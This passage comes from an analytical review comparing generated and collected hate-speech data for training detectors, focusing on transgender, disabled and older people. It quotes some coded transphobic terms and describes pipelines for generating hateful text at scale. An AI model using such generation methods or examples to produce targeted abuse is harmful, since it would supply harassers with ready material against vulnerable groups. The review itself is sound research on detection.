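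Casula and Tonelli conclude that the models struggle to follow two instructions at once. A larger generator did somewhat better, and fine-tuning usually helped. In their example, a request for hate about age produced an attack on white men. If such errors tend to favor race and gender, which dominate the seed data, requesting the same number of texts for each category will not produce a balanced dataset. Suppose 2,000 hateful texts requested about age pass the filter, but only 40% are about age. The training set then gains 800 examples about age and up to 1,200 in categories that already have plenty.

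The study doesn't give match rates for each category or for transgender people, so we can't tell whether age did worse than race. Newer models given the name of a specific group should do much better. But Zhang and colleagues labeled each PersonaHate text with the group named in the request, and none of their three human checks tested whether the text was about that group.

### What the human checks on PersonaHate measure

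The results from PersonaHate look more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues ran three checks on 400 items each, with three people judging every item. They chose 400 so that a percentage for the whole sample would be accurate to within about five points.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do people agree with the labels from the six automated judges? | The human majority agreed on 87.0% | Whether agreement is lower for some groups |
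| Do the texts pass as human? | Annotators took 59.0% for human-written | Whether they resemble real attacks on the group |
| Are the speaker descriptions fair to the posts they came from? | Annotators flagged 3.2% as stereotyped | Whether the generated texts contain stereotypes about their targets |

The 87% match rate combines very different results on easy and hard texts. The three annotators agreed on 281 texts, and the automated label matched theirs on 276 of these. On the 119 texts that split the annotators, there were 72 matches, or about 61%, not far above a coin toss. The judges are reliable on blatant cases, but a detector most needs good examples of the disputed ones.

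Zhang and colleagues deliberately included texts with different levels of agreement among the judges, so the sample isn't typical of the dataset. Their F1 and agreement scores imply that about 60% of the sampled texts were hateful, compared with 13.9% of the whole collection and half of the balanced training set. If the 400 texts were spread evenly over 34 groups, each group would have about 12, far too few to check the labels for transgender women. The annotators used the same definition of hate speech as the automated judges, so they could catch a judge misapplying it but not a fault in the definition itself, such as its omission of age.

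In the second check, annotators tried to tell PersonaHate texts from human-written HateXplain posts. They recognised 77.5% of the human posts as human and 41% of the generated ones as generated, for an overall accuracy of 59.2%, where guessing would give 50%. They also rated the generated texts as slightly less natural, at 4.06 out of 5 against 4.47 for the human posts.

Annotators found the paraphrases much easier to spot. When Casula and colleagues mixed 125 human posts with 375 paraphrases, their annotators correctly identified the origin of 88%, compared with the 75% they would have scored by calling everything machine-written. They recognised about 90% of the paraphrases and, by implication, about 83% of the human posts. The annotators were specialists, which probably accounts for some of the difference. A text written as a character's opinion may also sound more natural than a polite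 rewording of an insult.

Passing as human-written is a weak test of a synthetic example's usefulness. A fluent sentence can contain an accusation that no one makes about the group, and an annotator who doesn't know how people attack that group is unlikely to notice.

The third check is the easiest to misread because it covers only the descriptions of imagined speakers. Annotators compared each description with its source post, rated its accuracy at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and flagged 3.2% of the descriptions as stereotyped. That 3.2% doesn't show how stereotyped the generated texts are, because even if a bigot is described fairly, the text written in that person's voice could still repeat stereotypes about the target.

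### Judges that share the detectors' weaknesses

If the systems that label the new examples miss hate against some groups, as the filter in Casula and Tonelli's experiments did, those errors carry over into the training data. Having several systems vote on each label doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Suppose each of six judges independently recognises a share p of the hateful texts about a group, and a text needs four votes to be labelled hateful, as in PersonaHate. The share that gets the right label is

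P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The three terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six votes. If p is 80%, the vote labels 90% of the hateful texts correctly, which is better than any single judge. If p is 60%, the figure is 54%, and if p is 40%, it is only 18%. Voting therefore widens the gap between groups, for example from 20 points to 36 for groups at 80% and 60%. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the result closer to that of a single judge, but a gap would remain.

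The missed texts can also end up as harmless examples. Suppose there are 23,000 generated texts about each of two groups, 3,000 of each 23,000 are hateful, and no harmless text is flagged as hateful. For the group where p is 80%, about 300 hateful texts join the harmless pool and make up 1.5% of it. For the group where p is 60%, nearly 1,400 do, or 6.4%. If the developer then draws 1,000 harmless examples per group, about 15 for the first group and 64 for the second will be hateful, and they will train the detector to ignore attacks on those groups.

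This concern is strongest for older people, because Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised so few ageist posts. It is weaker for transgender people, because Llama Guard 3, another of the six judges, seems to catch blunt attacks on them. A judge can also label harmless posts as hateful, as GPT-5-mini did for Becker and colleagues, and a detector trained on its labels would learn to do the same.

Becker and colleagues also report apparent circularity in a test set. On the original HateBenchSet texts, which people had labelled, OpenAI's newer moderation tool scored an F1 of 0.838, slightly behind the best detector's 0.844. On the new texts, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had labelled, it scored 0.891, and the runner-up scored about 0.83. They attribute this lead to OpenAI having made both the detector and the labelling model. The scores don't prove this, because the texts changed as well as the labeller. Scoring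 the detectors on only the 900 new texts that Becker and colleagues had labelled by hand would be a better test.

PersonaHate also relied on a detector before generating any text. Zhang and colleagues built its hateful speakers only from 4chan posts that were longer than 500 characters and that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. Jin and colleagues found that Perspective missed more hate against disabled people than against most groups, so speakers who mainly attack disabled people are probably under-represented. The length rule also excludes people who write only short sneers.

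### Refusals change who writes the hate

Models differ greatly in what they will write, so the finished dataset over-represents the most permissive ones. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' figures for each model and, calculated from them, the share of PersonaHate's hateful texts that each model supplied.

| Generator | Requests that gave usable text | Usable texts labelled hateful | Share of all hateful texts |
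|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 26.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B wrote more than a quarter of the hateful texts. The three commercial models together wrote 5.5% of the hateful texts and about 23% of the harmless ones. If Zhang and colleagues drew their balanced training set without regard to the generator, about four in five of the commercial models' texts in it are harmless. A detector could then learn to treat those models' style as a sign that a text is harmless, whatever it says about the group. Nobody has tested whether this happened, but drawing equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each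 generator would prevent it.

Refusals also varied by group. The models received 36,560 requests about each group and returned usable texts for 56% of those about Jews and 71% of those about men. The rate for transgender women, transgender men and transgender people in general was between 62% and 63%, close to the overall rate of 64%. Taking equal numbers of texts from each group evens out the quantities, but a group that the cautious models refuse to discuss will still get more of its examples from the permissive ones.

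Removing refusals may also remove useful examples. After searching for typical refusal phrases, Zhang and colleagues ran a second pass to catch disguised refusals, including texts that discussed hate speech in the abstract. This identified another 8.6% of outputs, and as many as 14.0% of Claude's. Some of those may have been harmless discussions of prejudice, which are useful examples because detectors often mistake them for hate.

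A missed refusal enters the data as a harmless statement about the group, although nobody on a social network writes such texts. In Becker and colleagues' hand check of 900 texts, GPT-5-mini gave the label "harmless" to 33 outputs that people had marked as refusals.

Refusals also change over time, so the same procedure doesn't always give the same dataset. From the same number of requests, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079 hateful texts for the original HateBenchSet and 455 in the repetition, and the outputs counted as refusals rose from 355 to 1,043. Becker and colleagues attribute the change to OpenAI's current version of the model. But refusals by the open model OPT fell from 703 to 24. OpenAI's safeguards can't explain that fall, which may be partly due to the repetition using GPT-5-mini instead of human labellers.

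### Stereotyped and dated text about transgender people

There is little evidence on this question. Zhang and colleagues compared the variety of texts about each group in PersonaHate and in HateBenchSet, which was generated from simple requests without an imagined speaker. They measured variety as the average difference in meaning between two texts about the same group.

| Group | HateBenchSet | PersonaHate |
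|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (unspecified) | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| Transgender men | 0.454 | 0.558 |
| Transgender women | 0.455 | 0.544 |
| Women | 0.588 | 0.548 |
| Average of 34 groups | 0.512 | 0.580 |

HateBenchSet's texts about transgender people are less varied than average and much less varied than its texts about women. Zhang and colleagues list transgender people among the groups for which simple requests tend to produce "a narrow set of stereotyped outputs". The low figures support "narrow", but they don't measure stereotyping, since texts can be repetitive without using stereotypes, or can use many different ones.

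The improvement in PersonaHate is also uncertain. The comparison is supposed to cover only hateful texts, but the number given for transgender people is 9,742, although the judges labelled only 1,744 of PersonaHate's texts about them hateful. The comparison probably includes harmless texts, which would make PersonaHate look more varied than its hateful texts are.

In the paraphrasing study's word lists, none of the ten most telling words for gender refers to transgender people, either in the original posts or in any of the three models' paraphrases. Most refer to women or are general insults, so a detector trained on this data learns about gender-based hate mainly from attacks on women. The paraphrase that asked someone to "kindly halt this conduct" also replaced "queer" with "unconventional gender identities", a phrase attackers are unlikely to use.

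Older people have the same problem. None of the ten most telling words for age refers to them, in either the original posts or Mixtral's paraphrases. The only age-related word on the list for the original posts is "kids", and the list for the paraphrases includes "children" and "mother".

The evidence that generated examples are dated is indirect. "Homosexual", the top word for sexuality in Mixtral's paraphrases, is a clinical term that many gay people consider old-fashioned. PersonaHate's hateful speakers come from posts written between June 2016 and November 2019, and one of the posts Zhang and colleagues print is about Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the presidency. The models that wrote the texts are newer and may have supplied more recent themes. But none of these studies compared generated attacks on transgender people with recent real ones, so they don't show whether a detector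 trained on PersonaHate would recognise the arguments people use against transgender people in 2026.

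## How does generating hate speech compare with collecting it?

Generating examples costs far less than collecting them, and the cost doesn't rise when attacks on a group are rare. Collected posts contain the words people actually use, and members of the targeted group can decide which posts count as attacks. Developers can now combine generated and collected examples of attacks on transgender people, because researchers published a carefully labelled English dataset in 2025. Dedicated collection has produced very little data on attacks against disabled and older people.

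### Datasets built for neglected groups

Most datasets about hatred of LGBTQ+ people give transgender and gay people a single label, but the 2021 collection of YouTube comments by Bharathi Raja Chakravarthi and colleagues has separate labels for homophobia and transphobia. The part that mixes Tamil and English has 6,033 comments, and by Chan and colleagues' count 649 of them are homophobic or transphobic. Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025), in *TIDEs*, point out that the English data from the same project has only 13 comments labelled transphobic.

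The Italian competition HODI (2023) supplied 5,000 posts, 2,008 of them labelled "homotransphobic", a term that covers both homophobia and transphobia. A 2023 study of Twitter in several languages, by Locatelli, Damo and Nozza, also treats the two together. *HODIAT* (2025) adds labels for aggressiveness and target to Italian homotransphobic posts, and in its experiments training on labelled posts worked better than prompting a model. *MuSeD* (2025) covers Spanish videos from TikTok and BitChute. Some of the videos discriminate against transgender people, but the dataset's listed targets are only women and LGBTQ+ people.

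Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues (2025) tried to cover nine groups at once in *MuLTa-Telegram*. They gathered about 3.6 million Italian and Polish Telegram messages from 2022, starting from channels known for hate or disinformation. For three quarters of the dataset, they picked messages with at least two keywords about the same group. Native speakers then labelled 3,936 messages and found 660 hateful. Only four of these attacked disabled people, all in Italian, and age was not among the nine groups.

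| Dataset | Language | Labelled posts | Attacks on LGBTQ+ people | Label for transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments (2021) | Tamil-English | 6,033 | 649 | Separate |
| HODI (2023) | Italian | 5,000 | 2,008 | Shared with gay people |
| MuLTa-Telegram (2025) | Italian | 2,002 | 79 | Shared with gay people |
| MuLTa-Telegram (2025) | Polish | 1,934 | 49 | Shared with gay people |
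| TIDEs (2025) | English | 3,479 | 1,572 | The only target |

TIDEs is the most useful of these for transgender people. Lameiro and colleagues collected posts from four platforms because transphobia differs between them. The Truth Social posts were mostly right-wing hostility, the Tumblr posts used the rhetoric of feminists who reject trans women, and the YouTube posts were casual remarks. The first author and one of four paid annotators, all trans or nonbinary, labelled each post.

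A detector trained on TIDEs reached an F1 of 0.81 on held-out posts, against 0.72 for Perspective's toxicity score at its best threshold. The paper gives Perspective a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.59, but the reported accuracy of 0.63 makes sense only if those figures are swapped. If so, Perspective caught about nine in ten transphobic posts, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong. The TIDEs detector did worst on Reddit and YouTube, and Lameiro and colleagues say it needs more work before anyone uses it to remove posts.

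Much less data exists for the other two groups. In 2024, Casula and Tonelli wrote that nobody had built a dataset specifically about ableism or ageism. New-Wave Hate, from the same year, has some ageist posts. The Telegram messages included only four attacks on disabled people, which suggests that a general search won't fill the gap, even with keywords for the group.

### Money and time

Zhang and colleagues report that generating PersonaHate took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor. They made the same number of requests for each of the 34 groups, so adding another group would take about $3.50 in fees and a little over an hour of processor time, however rarely people attack that group.

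Labelling cost extra, mostly in fees for the judge models. Six automated judges labelled each of 791,283 texts, giving about 4.7 million verdicts. Zhang and colleagues put the labelling time at about 80 hours, but the passage with that figure describes three judges instead of six, so the whole job may have taken longer.

Human labels would have cost far more. Rahman and colleagues paid 52 cents a tweet for labels from three crowd workers. At that rate, labelling every PersonaHate text would cost about $411,000, and labelling just the balanced training set about $35,000.

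A modest research grant can cover the cost of collecting a small dataset about one group. Lameiro and colleagues paid their annotators $20 an hour. If each post took 30 seconds (an assumption, not a figure from the study), the paid half of the labelling took 29 hours and cost $580. That excludes the time spent finding the posts and meeting to settle 543 disagreements.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to rely on generated text about transgender people, at least in English, but a much stronger one for text about disabled people. Labelling the Telegram messages at 52 cents each would cost about $2,000 and yield four attacks on disabled people. PersonaHate has 14,056 texts that its judges labelled as hate against them.

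PersonaHate's price also leaves out human work that others had already paid for. Zhang and colleagues used 14,385 labelled HateXplain posts to choose the judges' voting threshold, and they needed human-written datasets to test whether their detectors worked on real posts.

### How much of the saving comes from automated labels?

A developer can also collect real posts and have a model label them, which saves most of the labelling cost without generating any text. Leonardelli and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.1 70B label the training messages that their annotators had labelled. They trained detectors on each set of labels and compared the detectors on messages labelled by people.

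| Training labels | Italian macro-F1 | Polish macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, on Telegram messages | 0.717 | 0.846 |
| Llama, on the same messages | 0.705 | 0.658 |
| Existing datasets from other platforms | 0.672 | 0.500 |

In Italian, detectors trained on the automated labels did almost as well as those trained on human labels. In Polish, which Llama doesn't officially support, they did much worse, but still better than detectors trained on human-labelled posts from other platforms. Part of the advantage of human labels probably comes from the detectors learning the annotators' habits, since the same people labelled the test messages. Two annotators who labelled the same 200 Polish messages had an agreement of only 0.41 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.68 in Italian.

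Automated labels had a clear advantage when Leonardelli and colleagues trained a single detector on both Italian and Polish. The detector scored 0.674 for Italian and 0.657 for Polish with Llama's labels, compared with 0.589 and 0.564 with human labels. The researchers suggest that the two teams of annotators applied the guidelines differently, while the model was more consistent.

Other projects use models for most of the labelling and people for the difficult cases. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), experts labelled the comments on which the models disagreed, and the researchers also compared the dataset's labels with a sample that experts had labelled independently. The independent sample matters because experts who review only disagreements never see attacks that every model missed. Such attacks could be common for ageism, because some commercial models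 miss almost all of it.

### Who has to read the posts

Reading abuse all day can harm annotators, and researchers often give this as a reason to generate data. PersonaHate's three human checks needed about 3,600 individual judgements for 791,283 texts, while TIDEs needed about 7,000 for 3,479 posts, not counting the meetings. PersonaHate required about half as much reading in total and far less per text. Most of that reduction again comes from automated labelling, which would reduce reading just as much for real posts.

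The problem is most serious when members of the targeted group do the labelling. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) notes that the people best at labelling anti-trans content are also those it affects most. To limit the harm, Lameiro and colleagues met each annotator before hiring to explain the project and its possible effects, encouraged frequent breaks, and let annotators stop at any time without penalty. They also treated the annotators as members of the research team, whereas crowd workers usually have little contact with researchers.

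These measures seem sensible, but Lameiro and colleagues adopted them to protect the annotators and didn't compare them with ordinary practice, so it's unclear from their study how much harm the measures prevented. Generated data doesn't remove the problem, because someone from the group still has to check whether the texts resemble real attacks, and reading machine-written abuse about oneself may not be much easier.

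### Privacy and posts that disappear

A collected dataset republishes things people wrote for another purpose. Removing usernames helps, but a search engine can sometimes find the author from the exact wording. This also affects people who wrote harmless posts. For TIDEs, Lameiro and colleagues needed harmless posts about trans topics and took some from ten trans-related Reddit forums, where many of the writers are probably trans.

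Researchers who collect posts limit what they reveal in different ways. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and usernames with placeholders and deleted the names and descriptions of channels. Casula and Tonelli slightly reworded the posts they printed as examples. *HP-BERT* (2025), on hatred of Hindus, has a public dataset of 8,000 tweets with only ID numbers and labels, so anyone who wants the text has to get it from the platform.

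Sharing only post IDs protects users who later delete their posts, but the dataset shrinks as they do so and as platforms remove abusive posts. Twitter, now X, also no longer gives researchers easy access. The losses may be uneven. If a platform removes slurs against gay people more reliably than coded attacks on trans people, the remaining posts will misrepresent the abuse aimed at both groups.

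Synthetic text avoids most of these problems, but PersonaHate still draws on real people. Zhang and colleagues published the speaker descriptions they selected, more than half of which GPT-4o had inferred from real 4chan posts. One example in the paper gives the writer's background in law enforcement, legal training and wish to emigrate, next to the original post and its ID number. 4chan users are usually anonymous, so the risk is probably small, but the method would be harder to defend on a platform where people use their names.

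### Who decides what counts as an attack

The posts that Lameiro and colleagues collected show how people attack trans people without naming them. Some writers used abbreviations such as "TIM" (for "trans-identified male"), and others complained about "males" when they meant trans women. One post told women that males are biologically incapable of love or empathy. It didn't mention trans people, but the annotators agreed it was very likely transphobic.

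That judgement is open to dispute, since the writer may only have been hostile to men. A detector trained on many such labels could flag women who complain about men. Lameiro and colleagues recognise that users will disagree about these posts, and they gave some of them extra labels such as "anti-man" so that developers could treat them separately. The annotators also disagreed at first on about 16% of posts, and nearly half of those were from Tumblr. Belonging to a group doesn't settle every case, but it brings knowledge that outsiders usually lack. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about language models' answers in *Transphobia Is in the Eye of the Prompter*. Anti-trans sentiment in those answers was often subtle, and interpreting it took trans people with varied perspectives.

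Other projects involve targeted groups at different stages. Leonardelli and colleagues chose their nine groups with the help of non-governmental organisations, but hired annotators for their language and expertise. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence from Africa and the Levant, the researchers worked with local civil society organisations to recruit native speakers who identify as women. They did this because people from a targeted group often label posts differently from the majority, and a majority vote hides those differences. They acknowledge that women alone can't represent every perspective on such violence. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, point to work on African languages that involves local communities in defining hate speech.

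Zhang and colleagues gave targeted groups no say in the definition of hate speech and left community review of ambiguous texts to future work. A group that objected to the definition, as older people might, would have had no way to change it.

Local knowledge also affects which attacks a dataset contains. Among the Telegram messages, 99 hateful Italian ones targeted people of colour, compared with eight Polish ones, while the Polish messages more often attacked Ukrainian refugees. A generator might not write about those refugees unless asked to. Collection can miss attacks too. The Truth Social posts in TIDEs were found by searching for "transgender", so they all contain that word and can't include the most indirect attacks.

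### Misuse, and how much to release

A published collection of generated hate could help someone who wants to harass a group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that their work adds little new capability because the models they used were already public. They promise to set terms of responsible use, edit instructions where necessary, and not release an unrestricted tool for generating hate. The release includes the selected speaker descriptions, the code for the whole process and a representative subset of the training data.

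This keeps most of the texts out of circulation but does much less to stop someone from producing more. Anyone with the code and a few hundred dollars could probably make a similar collection. Withholding the code would make that harder. Sharing data only with researchers who ask would let the team check who they are, but teams move on and stop answering requests, and small organisations may find it hard to prove they are legitimate.

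How much danger the texts add also depends on what is already available. The public 4chan archive that Zhang and colleagues drew on has more than 300,000 long posts that Perspective scored highly for attacks on identity, so PersonaHate's roughly 110,000 hateful texts are not an unusually large collection. But they are sorted by target, which makes them easier to use against a particular group.

Developers may also train later models on the generated text by accident. Copies can spread online without their labels, and a model trained on them could learn the stereotypes as ordinary statements about the group. Someone could also train a model on hate speech deliberately. Wullach and colleagues did so for research, training GPT-2 to write hateful posts. They used existing datasets, mostly of real posts, so this danger isn't limited to generated data.

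There are strong arguments for open release. Outsiders can check the labels group by group, whereas PersonaHate's own human checks were too small for that. Targeted communities can also build their own tools. Shinigami Eyes, a browser extension described by Lameiro and colleagues, marks accounts as hostile or friendly to trans people, but its list of accounts isn't public, so nobody else can verify it or build on it. Lameiro and colleagues released TIDEs with its labelling guide partly so that trans people could make filters without depending on a platform's policies. Leonardelli and colleagues also published their full dataset and keyword list.

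Releasing collected posts about a neglected group seems better than withholding them, as long as the researchers protect the people who wrote them, because the posts were already public and the labels are scarce. For a large generated collection, a labelled sample that covers every group evenly would let outsiders check most of what matters. A full release would mainly add more examples, which is also what a harasser would want.

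### Combining the two

Casula and Tonelli's experiments already mix human and synthetic text, but only about 260 of their 1,000 real posts were hateful, and those were spread across all groups. The TIDEs training set has roughly 1,260 transphobic posts. A developer starting from those would have nearly five times as many hateful examples, all about one group, and could generate more from language that trans annotators had recognised as hostile.

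Better seed data should also improve the filter, because a detector trained on TIDEs would recognize more kinds of transphobia than one trained on those 1,000 posts. It might still reject the most unusual texts, so annotators should check a sample of its rejections. Word-level edits are also worth including, because they are cheaper than generated text and often did as well.

The test data should come from people, and members of the group should check it. A good test set will show how much wrong training labels harm the classifier, which a bad one can hide. Checking test data is also the most effective use of a small amount of community time. In TIDEs, 45% of the posts were transphobic, so finding the 250 hateful posts needed for a reasonable measure of recall would mean labelling about 550. With two annotators each spending 30 seconds a post, this would take roughly nine hours of work in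 total, or $180 at TIDEs' pay rate, plus time to discuss disagreements.

Such a test would share the weaknesses of its sources, since that 45% comes from sampling places where transphobia is common. Some of those places are easy to find. *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube* (2025) ran a detector on 49,000 comments from the channels of five right-wing commentators and flagged 7,965, or 16%, as probably transphobic. Attacks in ordinary conversation are harder to sample, but annotators could cover some of them by writing short test cases, each with a harmless counterpart, using the TIDEs guide to common transphobic arguments as a starting point. Cases built on coded terms would test language that HateCheck largely leaves out.
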